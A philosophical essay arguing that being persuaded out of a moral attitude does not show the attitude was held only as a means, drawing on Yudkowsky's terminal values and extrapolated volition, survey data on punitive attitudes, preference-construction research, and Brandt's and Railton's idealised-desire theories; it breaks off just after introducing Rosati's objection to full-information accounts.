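# Why susceptibility to persuasion does not show that a moral attitude is non-terminal

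## What does it mean to hold a moral attitude for its own sake?

A moral attitude is a person's judgment or feeling that something is right, wrong, good, bad or deserved. People hold some of these attitudes because of something else they believe. A parent may think it wrong to skip a vaccination only because she believes that vaccines protect children, and she would change her view if she came to believe the opposite. Other attitudes don't seem to depend on a further belief in this way. Most people who think it bad that a child is in pain could not name a further purpose that the child's comfort serves, and would find it odd to be asked for one.

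A *terminal attitude* is a moral attitude that a person holds for its own sake, not because another belief or goal supports it. A *derived attitude* is one that a person holds because of some other belief or value, and would have no reason to keep without it. The difference matters when an argument persuades someone to give up a moral view. One might conclude that she never held the view for its own sake, and that she would have given it up anyway once she had thought things through. The *inference from persuadability* is this step from "people can be persuaded out of this attitude" to "the attitude is not terminal". Whether it is a good inference depends on what "terminal" means and on what thinking things through would involve.

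### Ends, means and supporting beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, drew a closely related distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, a man whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life. He wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. His desire to save her life does not depend on any such prediction. Yudkowsky calls the first kind of value instrumental and the second terminal.

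He makes the contrast exact with a simple model of a decision-maker. The model has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and a probability function P, which gives the chance of each outcome O if the decision-maker takes action A. The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

Suppose the man's utility function U assigns 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies", and he believes her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug are then 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives it to her. If the two probabilities were swapped, he would withhold it, although U would be the same. Terminal values are part of U, whereas instrumental values depend on the probabilities P, so they change when beliefs about the facts change.

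"Derived" is somewhat broader than "instrumental", because an attitude can depend on another belief without being a means to anything. Someone may think that thieves ought to suffer because a scripture teaches it, rather than because of what punishing them would achieve. Her attitude is still derived, since she would lose it if she lost her faith and had no other reason for it.

A terminal attitude need not be absolute. Yudkowsky considers the objection that a man who wants to save his sister would not do so if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish is in a sense conditional on its consequences, but the sensible reading is that he values her life for itself and values other things too. How strong an attitude is also doesn't determine whether it is terminal. A person can be furious about a tax for purely derived reasons, and have a mild terminal preference that old forests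 go on existing.

People cannot tell from how a moral attitude feels whether they hold it for its own sake. As Yudkowsky points out, "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to cut crime may need a moment to notice that she wants less crime for the sake of something else, such as human lives. Her opponent may care about freedom as an end or for what it brings. Hypothetical questions such as "Would you still want this if it had no such effect?" can help people trace where an attitude comes from, but Yudkowsky thinks the work is error-prone and compares it to archaeology. A person's sincere statement that she holds a view for its own sake is therefore evidence that she does, but not proof.

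### What a person would want on reflection

*Extrapolation* means working out what a person would value if they knew more and reflected well. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the simplest case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, and giving him box A would not really help him.

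Yudkowsky built on this idea in *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, his proposal that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want after such extrapolation. The extrapolation changes several things about people at once. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked in the boxes. They would think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. They would have "grown up farther together", because people form their values in company. And they would be more the people they wish they were. The proposal is "coherent" in that the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and holds back where they diverge or conflict. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky declared parts of his text obsolete before he had finished it, chiefly because he had mixed up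 a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

The clause about being the people we wish we were allows extrapolation to set aside motives a person wishes he did not have, which the diamond case does not show. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting others. In fact Fred wants Steve dead because he hates him, and the talk of protecting others is rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, he would look back on his plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense. He adds that this extrapolation goes further than the one about the diamond, because Fred would accept the point about the boxes as soon as he heard it but might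 need a great deal of education and argument to accept the point about Steve.

### The view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer

Punishment is a good test case because people can support it for different reasons. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that their suffering is good in itself. Someone who sincerely holds this view has a terminal attitude. But many people who say "he deserves to suffer" may be thinking of the crimes that a harsh sentence would prevent, or of what God commands, in which case their attitude is derived.

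Some people take the view very far. David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, report a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only the 1,084 respondents, about a third, who passed two attention checks, reported answering honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves. (The contradiction check compared the share of humanity that a respondent thought deserved extremely happy lives with the share that he thought deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers dropped anyone whose two figures came to more than 110%.)

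The researchers' main question was whether respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Because a single "agree" is weak evidence, they counted only respondents who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of all people deserve such pain forever. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed and met both conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were similar or slightly lower for two other statements: that the world should have a system for making deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

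Althaus and colleagues are rightly cautious about these numbers. People answer abstract hypotheticals unreliably, the online panels do not represent their countries, translation may have shifted meanings, and paid respondents have a reason to click through quickly. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have read the hell question as little more than "Evil people: Yay or boo?" The results also depend heavily on how strictly responses are counted. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the hell statement, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions, in a sample of which only 13% had passed the quality checks. The main results held under both looser and tighter inclusion rules, although respondents in the tightest sample were somewhat less punitive. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the whole pattern would be hard to explain as random clicking.

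The survey measures endorsement, which does not show whether the attitude is terminal. Three respondents could give the same answers for different reasons. One thinks that the torment of evil people is good in itself. Another thinks that the threat of hell keeps people decent, a motive that Althaus and colleagues raise as a possible reason for inconsistent answers. The third believes that divine justice requires a hell and that humans should create one if none exists. Even the question about what people "deserve" does not distinguish them, since a believer can base her answer on her religion.

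The correlations in the data do not settle the question either. Agreement with the hell statement correlated with agreement that some people, texts or traditions provide absolute truths (a rank correlation of about 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match), which fits the idea that religious or ideological authority supports the attitude for some respondents. But it also correlated with a measure of sadism (0.25), and the researchers describe most people in the UK and China as atheist or agnostic, so belief in scripture can hardly explain all of the agreement. Althaus and colleagues also cite psychological experiments on motives for punishing to support the claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive.

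By the definitions above, an attitude is terminal if it is held at least partly for its own sake. A person can want a murderer to suffer for its own sake and also believe that the suffering deters others. If someone convinces her that it deters nobody, she will probably support it less firmly, but she will still have a reason to support it. Her attitude is therefore terminal, even though her belief in deterrence gave it extra support.

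It can also be unclear which beliefs count as support for an attitude. A juror who wants the defendant to suffer will drop the wish on learning that he is innocent, but her attitude towards the guilty has not changed. Free will is a harder case. Althaus and colleagues reject retributivism partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve anything. A retributivist who came to agree with them about free will might say that her attitude had lost its foundation, or that she still thinks people who freely choose evil ought to suffer but now believes there are no such people.

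### Terminal now, or kept on reflection?

People often confuse whether a person holds an attitude for its own sake now with whether she would still hold it after extrapolation. The simple decision model makes this mistake easy because U stays fixed and new information can only alter P. Anything that changes when the decision-maker learns something must therefore have been instrumental, so for such an agent the two questions have the same answer. But Yudkowsky notes in the 2004 text that human psychology does not run on utility functions, and under his own procedure people's wish to be different can change what they want. For human beings the two questions can therefore have different answers, which leaves four possible combinations.

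A man who supports long and painful sentences because he believes they deter murder has a derived attitude. If his belief is true, the more he learns, the more justified his attitude will seem to him, and he may keep it through any amount of study and reflection. It would be a mistake to conclude that he values the suffering for itself, since he would drop his support if the evidence turned against deterrence.

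Now suppose that the belief is false and that he has no other reason for wanting the sentences. Full information removes the attitude, just as it removes Fred's wish for box A. The inference from persuadability assumes this pattern, in which someone loses a moral view because a belief supporting it proves false, and this surely happens often.

A terminal attitude can also survive reflection. A woman might think that a murderer ought to suffer even if nobody would ever hear of it and it would prevent nothing. She could study deterrence, the childhoods of violent criminals and the roots of her own anger, honestly weigh the best case for mercy, and still think it good that he suffers. Reflection does not guarantee that she will change her mind. Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanatics in particular might keep their values even after idealisation.

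People overlook the remaining combination, in which someone holds an attitude for its own sake and can still be persuaded to give it up. The same woman might want the murderer to suffer, and want nothing further from it, but also value compassion for its own sake and dislike how vengeful she becomes when she thinks about him. On reflection, she finds that compassion matters more to her, and in time she stops wanting him to suffer, even though none of her factual beliefs turned out to be false. Yudkowsky describes how such a change can start: "We may want things we don't want to want."

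Real people show this kind of split. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of torturing Hitler without end, but Althaus and colleagues report that he is adamant he would never want to act on it. The fantasy has no visible purpose beyond Hitler's suffering, though it is only a partial example, because an urge is not yet a considered moral view. In an earlier piece, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus observes that some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits would get rid of their cruel urges if they could, while others stand by those urges and regard empathy as weakness.

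Whether an attitude survives extrapolation also depends on the kind of extrapolation. The vengeful woman may go on wanting the murderer to suffer if she only learns more facts, but she may stop if she becomes the less vengeful person she wishes she were. Her initial attitude is terminal in both cases. Yudkowsky allows that a person's extrapolated wishes can be unpredictable or contradict each other, so some cases may have no definite answer.

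## Does changing someone's mind show that the attitude was never fundamental?

The vengeful woman gave up a terminal attitude because compassion mattered more to her. If her case is possible, the inference from persuadability fails. Writing the inference out in steps helps to find the fault:

1. Someone can persuade this person to give up a certain moral attitude.
2. Nobody can persuade a person to give up an attitude that she holds for its own sake.
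3. So this person does not hold the attitude for its own sake.
4. Attitudes that people do not hold for their own sake fall away under ideal reflection.
5. So this attitude would fall away under ideal reflection.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from 3 and 4, but the argument fails at premise 2. Premise 4 is also too sweeping, since a derived attitude can survive any amount of reflection when the belief it derives from is true.

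Talk can change an attitude without refuting a belief. If a woman wants a murderer to suffer and wants nothing further from it, her wish rests on no belief that an opponent could refute. But talk could still frighten or shame her, make her admire someone who thinks otherwise, or bring something she had neglected vividly to mind. Premise 2 is tempting because the word "terminal" makes an attitude sound like an axiom, which suggests that talk cannot change it.

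Suppose the man who fought to get penicillin for his sister joins a sect. Over two years its members wear down his attachment to his family, until he no longer cares whether she lives. He had wanted her survival for its own sake, and the sect talked him out of it. Hardly anyone would conclude from this change that he had only ever wanted it as a means to something else.

"Terminal" describes what an attitude rests on, not how well it withstands pressure. Persuasion can change an attitude that rests on nothing further, just as a flood can wash away the foundation of a house. Resistance to persuasion doesn't prove that an attitude is terminal either. A believer who thinks that thieves ought to suffer because a scripture teaches it has a derived attitude, but her faith may be so firm that nobody will ever talk her out of it.

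### What a recorded shift can be

Suppose a man tells a researcher that murderers ought to suffer, talks with someone for an hour, and then says they ought not to. The researcher has only his two questionnaire answers, and at least four different things could have happened between the first and the second.

The man may have lost a belief that supported his attitude, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was. If the man wanted murderers to suffer only because it would deter others, and the conversation convinced him that their suffering deters nobody, the inference is correct in his case.

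He may instead have noticed a conflict among his own commitments and resolved it. The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to produce this kind of change in research begun at Michigan State University in 1966. Other researchers had induced people to act against their attitudes, or had told them that people who mattered to them thought differently. Rokeach pointed out inconsistencies within people's own values that they had not noticed, expecting them to become dissatisfied with themselves. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), the message to college students was that ranking freedom high and equality low meant that they valued freedom for themselves, which implied that they cared less about everyone else's. A student who then ranks equality higher may have cared about both values all along and decided that she had weighed them badly, without discovering that equality is useful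 for anything.

Rokeach uses "terminal values" differently, to mean desirable end states as opposed to desirable ways of behaving. A woman who wants equality only because her religion demands it has a terminal value in Rokeach's sense, even though her attitude is derived. His experiments therefore illustrate how a conflict among commitments can change someone's mind, but they cannot establish that the changed attitudes were terminal.

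A terminal attitude may also give way to a new one without any such reckoning. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on how human values change, uses the term "value replacement" for a new value taking the place of an old one, as distinct from adding or refining a value. She cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or nearly dying, which can change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen. An hour of conversation will seldom change someone that much. Still, the other speaker might have described a prisoner's life so vividly that pity replaced the man's wish, even though he had never believed anything false about prisoners.

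Finally, perhaps only the man's answer changed. Ammann sets aside "pretend" changes, as when someone at gunpoint acts against values he still holds. Study participants may also change their answers to make a good impression on researchers. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland, describes an experiment that tested this explanation of Rokeach's results. Each participant read a text that included a message designed to produce high or low concern about being evaluated, or no such message. The text also hinted that one value, "a world of beauty", should be ranked higher or lower, or gave no hint.

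Participants with high concern who read the upward hint ranked beauty significantly higher than participants with low concern who read the same hint, and the difference was still there six weeks later. Among participants with low concern, the direction of the hint made no significant difference. This suggests that the wish for approval can produce an apparent change of values, but it does not show that the participants were only pretending. At six weeks, the group with high concern and an upward hint was also the only one that behaved differently. They may have kept up an appearance for the experimenter, or really come to value beauty more because they wanted approval. Either way, no one had corrected a belief on which their earlier ranking depended.

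### How much does a shift tell us?

A questionnaire could record the same two answers in all of these cases, so a shift does not prove that the attitude was derived. It could still be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. To update on the observation, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

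odds of derived to terminal after a shift = prior odds × P(shift | derived) / P(shift | terminal).

In an example with made-up numbers, 200 people share a moral attitude, which is derived for 100 of them and terminal for the other 100. An advocate does everything she can to talk them out of it, and succeeds with 40 people in the derived group and 30 in the terminal group. Of the 70 who gave it up, 40 (57%) had a derived attitude. Before she spoke, we would have put the probability that any one of them had a derived attitude at 50%, so her success is only weak evidence that their attitude was derived.

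Now suppose that she corrects a fact instead of making an appeal, for example by showing that harsh sentences do not reduce murder. 40 people with a derived attitude give it up, but only 5 with a terminal one do. The probability that someone who gave it up had a derived attitude is then 40 out of 45, or 89%.

| What the advocate does | Derived attitudes that shift | Terminal attitudes that shift | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "derived" after a shift | Probability of "derived" after no shift |
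|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues by every means | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 57% | 46% |
| Only corrects a fact | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 39% |

The two cases differ because a correction removes a reason for holding an attitude, whereas advocacy can also change an attitude without removing a reason for it. Someone who wants murderers to suffer for its own sake has no reason to stop when she hears that their suffering deters nobody. The illustrative rate for her is 5% rather than zero because she might take the correction as a hint about what decent people think, or give the answer she thinks the researcher wants. A shift here means giving up the attitude, not just supporting it less strongly.

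Premise 2 puts the success rate of persuasion on terminal attitudes at exactly zero, so a single success would prove that an attitude was derived. The weaker claim that terminal attitudes are somewhat harder to change is much more plausible, but it makes successful persuasion only weak evidence that an attitude was derived. It may not even be that, because some derived attitudes might be harder to change than some terminal ones. For example, a parent's opposition to skipping vaccinations is derived, but it rests on a well-documented belief. An advocate might find it easier to talk her out of a terminal attitude that she has never had to defend.

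The prior probability matters as well. Most people think it is bad for a child to be in pain, and one might put the prior probability that this view is derived at 10%. If an advocate then talked someone out of it, the same likelihood ratio of 1.33 would raise the probability only to 13%, and a ratio of 8 would raise it to 47%.

Repeated success adds only limited evidence. Two successful attempts by advocates would multiply the odds by 1.33 twice, raising a 50% probability to 64%, but only if the attempts were independent. A suggestible person is likely to yield both times, whatever his attitude rests on, and might yield just as readily to an advocate for the other side. Nobody knows the true rates, and to measure them researchers would first need another way to tell which attitudes are terminal.

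### Can learning a fact change a terminal attitude?

One can defend premise 2 by limiting it to changes caused by learning facts. On this view, a sect or a blow to the head can change what someone ultimately wants, but learning facts cannot, so any attitude that changes in response to a fact must have been derived. The decision model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* has a fixed utility function, so learning facts cannot change it. Ammann notes that if one applies expected utility theory to people, any real change in values has to count as undesirable drift or a failure of rationality, and a change that looks rational can only have been a change of strategy.

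In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) defends a related claim of David Hume's about human psychology. He argues that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises.

Sinhababu tests the claim on a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up in comfort, only vaguely aware of suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, with their lung disease, low wages and employers who break the law to keep out unions. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that vivid awareness of the workers' situation can move her without any earlier desire. Sinhababu replies that her shock is itself a sign of an earlier desire that people not suffer, which little in her home town had activated. To show that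 awareness isn't enough, he imagines Pinkerton, a somewhat sadistic man who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton sees the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly, and looks for a summer job helping management break the union.

Sinhababu plausibly reads Roberta's new wish to help the textile workers as derived from a concern she already had. But even if his principle had no exceptions, changing someone's attitude by persuasion would not show that it was never fundamental, because the principle covers only changes that come about through reasoning. Sinhababu accepts that reasoning can neither create nor eliminate hunger and lust, which come and go anyway, and that vivid images can temporarily strengthen a desire.

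Sinhababu retells a story of Hume's in which the Athenians voted down a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' fleets after hearing only that it was advantageous and unjust. He suggests that they might well have voted for it if they had been able to picture the burning ships and the raids that would follow. We would not infer from such a vote that they had never cared about justice for its own sake.

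The principle also allows reasoning to end in the loss of a terminal attitude. It requires some desire among the premises, but the attitude that changes need not have been derived from that desire. The vengeful woman can reason from her wish to be compassionate and stop wanting the murderer to suffer, even though that wish was never her reason for wanting the suffering.

The philosopher Michael Smith allows more than this. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, quotes him as saying that in deliberation we "create new and destroy old underived desires". Smith thinks people do this by asking whether a desire fits into a more coherent and unified set, and that believing they would want something else if they were fully rational can change what they want. Sinhababu rejects this because the reasoning Smith describes has no desire among its premises. If Smith is right, premise 2 fails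 even for pure reasoning.

Learning a fact can change an attitude without removing a reason for it. Suppose a woman has always felt contempt for beggars, then learns from old letters that she copied it from her father, whose cruelty she detests, and the contempt fades. Her contempt never depended on believing that the feeling was her own, so the discovery doesn't remove a reason for it. The contempt fades because it conflicts with her desire not to be like him.

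Someone could reply that her contempt was then not terminal, since a terminal attitude is one that learning cannot change. This makes premise 2 true by definition, at least for changes caused by learning, but "not terminal" now means only that the attitude changed when she learned something. It does not imply that she held the attitude because of another belief or goal, or that it would have disappeared under ideal reflection. To reach those conclusions, the defender has to return to the ordinary meaning of "terminal", and on that meaning premise 2 is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Even with the stipulated meaning, the defender would still have to show that a fact changed the person's mind, rather than the speaker's warmth or persistence.

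### Was the new attitude there all along?

Another defence treats the change as a discovery. When a man stops wanting murderers to suffer, perhaps nothing basic in him has changed, and the conversation has only brought out a merciful value he always had. Ammann discusses this idea at length because it threatens her thesis that values are malleable. She grants that this may sometimes happen, but only when the outcome was fully inevitable does she say that a fixed but latent value has "unfolded". If the person could, in the relevant sense, have taken a different path, she counts it as a change in values.

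Ammann gives the example of a child who judges all violence to be atrocious. He might grow up to be a pacifist, or the same horror of violence might convince him that the state needs a monopoly of force to keep the peace. An observer may be unsure which will happen only because the child's latent value is hidden. In that case, Ammann argues, positing such a value does not help the observer predict the child's future. But if the outcome really depends on what the child goes on to experience, then his early horror does not settle his adult values, and his values must change in some way.

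The example does not quite show that a terminal attitude can change, because the pacifist and the defender of the state may both ultimately want less violence and disagree about how to get it. Ammann's other main argument is that people with finite minds keep meeting situations they had never conceived of, and so must form new values. This is a good reason to doubt that people have a latent attitude to everything, but the argument has a similar limit, because someone can often judge a new technology by applying old concerns to it, and gaining an attitude is different from losing one.

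Ammann's criticism of the opposing method is stronger. Whenever an attitude changes, one can propose a deeper value that stayed the same. If Garry comes to love poetry, one can say that he was always after pleasure and has found a new source of it. One can likewise explain his liking for chocolate by a liking for tasty food, and explain that by a desire for pleasure. Ammann objects that, because there is no limit to how many layers one can add, the method "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)". Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help us predict whether he will get into jazz.

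The same objection applies to the claim that a merciful value lay beneath the man's wish for suffering. If the conversation had made him harsher, one could just as easily have said that it revealed a latent severity. And if one may always posit a deeper value, then every attitude counts as derived, including those that nobody has ever been talked out of. The argument would then reach the same conclusion whether or not anyone had persuaded this man.

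There can be independent evidence for a latent value, however. Sinhababu strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, though he says that most days he doesn't think about it. He could point to signs of this desire, such as how he would feel after a bad dream about her. He relies on the same sort of sign when he treats Roberta's dismay as evidence. If the man had long felt uneasy about his satisfaction when he read about executions, there would be some reason besides the shift itself to believe in his latent mercy. It still would not follow that he had wanted murderers to suffer for the sake of something else, because a person can have a terminal wish for suffering and a less noticeable terminal wish for mercy at the same time.

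### What if nobody has terminal attitudes?

Some people draw a more radical conclusion and doubt that human beings have terminal attitudes at all. When this doubt comes from having changed one's own mind, it does not support the inference from persuadability, because it already assumes premise 2. Suppose a man feels for years that freedom from authority is sacred, and attributes disagreement to some basic defect in his opponents. Then arguments change his mind, and he even comes to see something attractive in following a leader. He may think that if such a deep conviction could change, any of his convictions could, and that he has a shifting collection of intuitions rather than a system of values. But he concludes that his love of freedom was never terminal only because he assumes that a terminal attitude would have stayed.

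Experimental psychology offers independent support. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one when asked. Slovic quotes a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

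In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose, they picked each bet about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the large prize, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding, and to their surprise it held up.

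Another experiment is closer to morality because it concerned lives. Slovic describes a choice between two highway safety programmes, in which 67% of respondents chose the one that would save more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme, although no one had given any of the groups an argument about the value of a life.

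These results seriously challenge the idea that people have a complete ranking of everything they might want. They are less of a challenge to the idea that people have terminal attitudes. Everyone in the casino presumably preferred winning chips to losing them, however the question was worded, and respondents in the highway experiment presumably wanted both fewer deaths and lower costs. They seem to have decided on the spot how much money preventing a death was worth.

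Slovic also restricts the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and reports that two teams eliminated reversals like those in the casino, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A later book edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also called *The Construction of Preference*, raises the possibility that we must "sometimes" construct what we want. A review article, *Values and preferences*, adds that whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means. If it just means that they vary with context, then all preferences are constructed, but a wish can vary in strength with the context and still be a wish for something for its own sake.

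If the radical view is right and nobody has terminal attitudes, then step 3 is true of every attitude, whether or not persuasion can change it. One person's compassion for a child in pain would be no more terminal than another's wish that murderers suffer. People usually make the inference to single out one such attitude as shallow, and they could no longer use it for that.

The moderate view, on which people have settled attitudes to some questions and improvise on others, undermines the calculation above more seriously because it adds a third hypothesis, that there was no settled attitude to begin with. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the three hypotheses are equally likely at first, and that advocacy shifts 40% of derived attitudes, 30% of terminal ones and 60% of improvised answers. After a shift, the probability of "derived" falls slightly, from 33% to 31%, while that of "no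 settled attitude" rises to 46%. Many answers to the hell question in the survey by Althaus and colleagues may well have been improvised, since few respondents can have had a view beforehand on whether humanity should build a hell if none exists.

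## What separates learning and sound reflection from other influence?

In the example of the 200 people, correcting a fact revealed much more about what an attitude rests on than arguing by every available means. The kind of influence matters for extrapolation too. The sect that wore down a man's love for his sister changed his mind without helping him reflect, so not everything that changes minds counts as reflection. *Sound reflection* is a change of mind through true information, valid reasoning and comparison with one's other commitments. *Persuasion* is any deliberate attempt to change an attitude by communication, whether or not it gives good reasons, so it only sometimes leads to sound reflection. These definitions deal with the clear cases, but they don't specify how vividly a person should picture the facts, in what order she should learn them, or whether pity and anger may play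 a part.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a detailed answer in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and to define rational desire without using any value words. He called his test "cognitive psychotherapy". According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts a desire with relevant information by repeatedly representing that information to himself, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, and irrational otherwise.

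The procedure doesn't require anyone to know everything. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of his day, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. He goes through every item of this information that would have a specific effect on his desires.

Brandt excludes four kinds of influence from cognitive psychotherapy: prestige, evaluative language, extrinsic reward or punishment, and artificially induced feeling-states such as relaxation. He excludes them because each could bring in someone's values along with the facts. If a revered judge tells a man that vengeance is barbaric, the man may change his mind because of the judge's standing or the word "barbaric", without having learned anything. The procedure's name is misleading, since real therapists use many methods besides facts and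 logic.

Brandt applied the test to *intrinsic* desires, which he defined early on as desires that would persist if the person put their probable consequences out of mind. Such desires are close to what this report calls terminal attitudes. Brandt thought that facts and logic could extinguish even these. For instance, a childhood bite might leave a woman disliking dogs for no further reason. If she repeatedly and vividly pictured how most dogs behave, her dislike might fade, even though it never depended on a belief that most dogs bite. If Brandt is right about such cases, people can lose a terminal attitude through exposure to the truth alone.

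The test also counts a desire as rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that no amount of information removes it, and Brandt accepts this. Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and knows exactly why, would then be rational. Similarly, a man who learned as a boy to delight in the suffering of thieves might keep his delight through every session, while another man with a weaker version of it would lose his. Brandt's test would count the first man's attitude as rational simply because it is harder to remove.

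Sennett suggests a third category. Desires that the procedure changes would be irrational, those that it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those that it doesn't affect would be non-rational. At least a desire would then not count as rational just because it resists change. Sennett also objects that Brandt considers only how a person does respond to the facts, not how he should. The objection is fair, but a standard for how people should respond would probably bring back the value judgments that Brandt was trying to keep out.

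### Advice from an idealised self

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of cognitive error and mistakes about means. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts, and that only Railton appeals to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

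Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains why it helps to treat the idealised person as an adviser. She can want different things for herself than for her actual, less informed self. A woman who knew everything about her body would not want to see a doctor, but she would want her less informed self to make an appointment.

Michael Smith, who thinks deliberation can destroy underived desires, also appeals to an adviser. His adviser is fully rational, meaning that she has the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and has made her desires coherent and unified. Railton's adviser corrects errors about facts and means, while Smith's can also revise ends that don't fit with the others. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, whereas Railton lets a person's good depend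 on what that person is like.

These theories are mostly about what is good for a person or what she has reason to do, but we can apply their tests to a moral attitude too. Suppose a man wants murderers to suffer. Brandt would ask whether the wish would survive vivid exposure to the facts. Railton would ask whether the man, if fully informed, would want his actual self to have it. The wish might pass Brandt's test and still fail Railton's, because the informed man sees how much of his life he has spent on hatred and wants his actual self to lose the wish.

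### Can anyone present the facts neutrally?

All of these procedures require someone to take in facts, which have to be represented in some way. Velleman objects to Brandt that a person can represent the same facts in different ways, and that different representations can move him differently. There may then be no single answer to what he would want after vivid exposure to the facts.

One description of a twenty-year sentence for murder follows the prisoner, who hears about his daughter's wedding over the telephone and leaves prison too old to find work. Another follows the victim's daughter, who marries without her father there and knows that the man who killed him will be out before she is fifty. Both descriptions can be true, vivid and free of evaluative words, so Brandt's rules allow both. A man who pictures the prisoner every evening for a month may end up with a different view of punishment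 from a man who pictures the daughter. Someone could picture both, but he would still have to decide how long to dwell on each.

Loeb (1995) raises a similar objection about the manner of presentation. Theories like Brandt's are appealing largely because a person's desires seem to get better as she becomes better informed. If her desires changed because of the way the facts appeared to her, it is harder to see the change as an improvement. Loeb thinks that all such theories ultimately fail on this point because they take a causal approach, based on what information would cause a person to want. Information can cause a desire without giving a reason for it, as when a description of surgery puts someone off his lunch.

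Even simple facts raise the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon can give both figures, but she has to give one first. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive ways of steering choices, infer that deliberately picking one wording is not manipulative, since some wording is unavoidable. The entry gives the counterexample of a man on a packed subway train who cannot help bumping into people, but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a speaker who cannot avoid framing the facts may still be at fault for choosing a frame to get her way.

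A defender of idealisation can reply that an attitude may have authority if the person would reach it under every accurate description, presented in any order. Fred's preference for the box with the diamond would pass this test, because no accurate description of the two boxes would make him prefer the other one. I think this reply succeeds for a large class of ordinary mistakes. But where accurate descriptions lead to different attitudes, as the two about the murderer may, "what he would want if he knew the facts" has no definite answer until someone chooses among the presentations.

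### Does full information change who is judging?

Connie Rosati (1995) raises a different problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*: becoming fully informed may turn someone into a person whose wishes have no claim on who she was before. Norlin (1995) sets out two arguments in a review of the paper.

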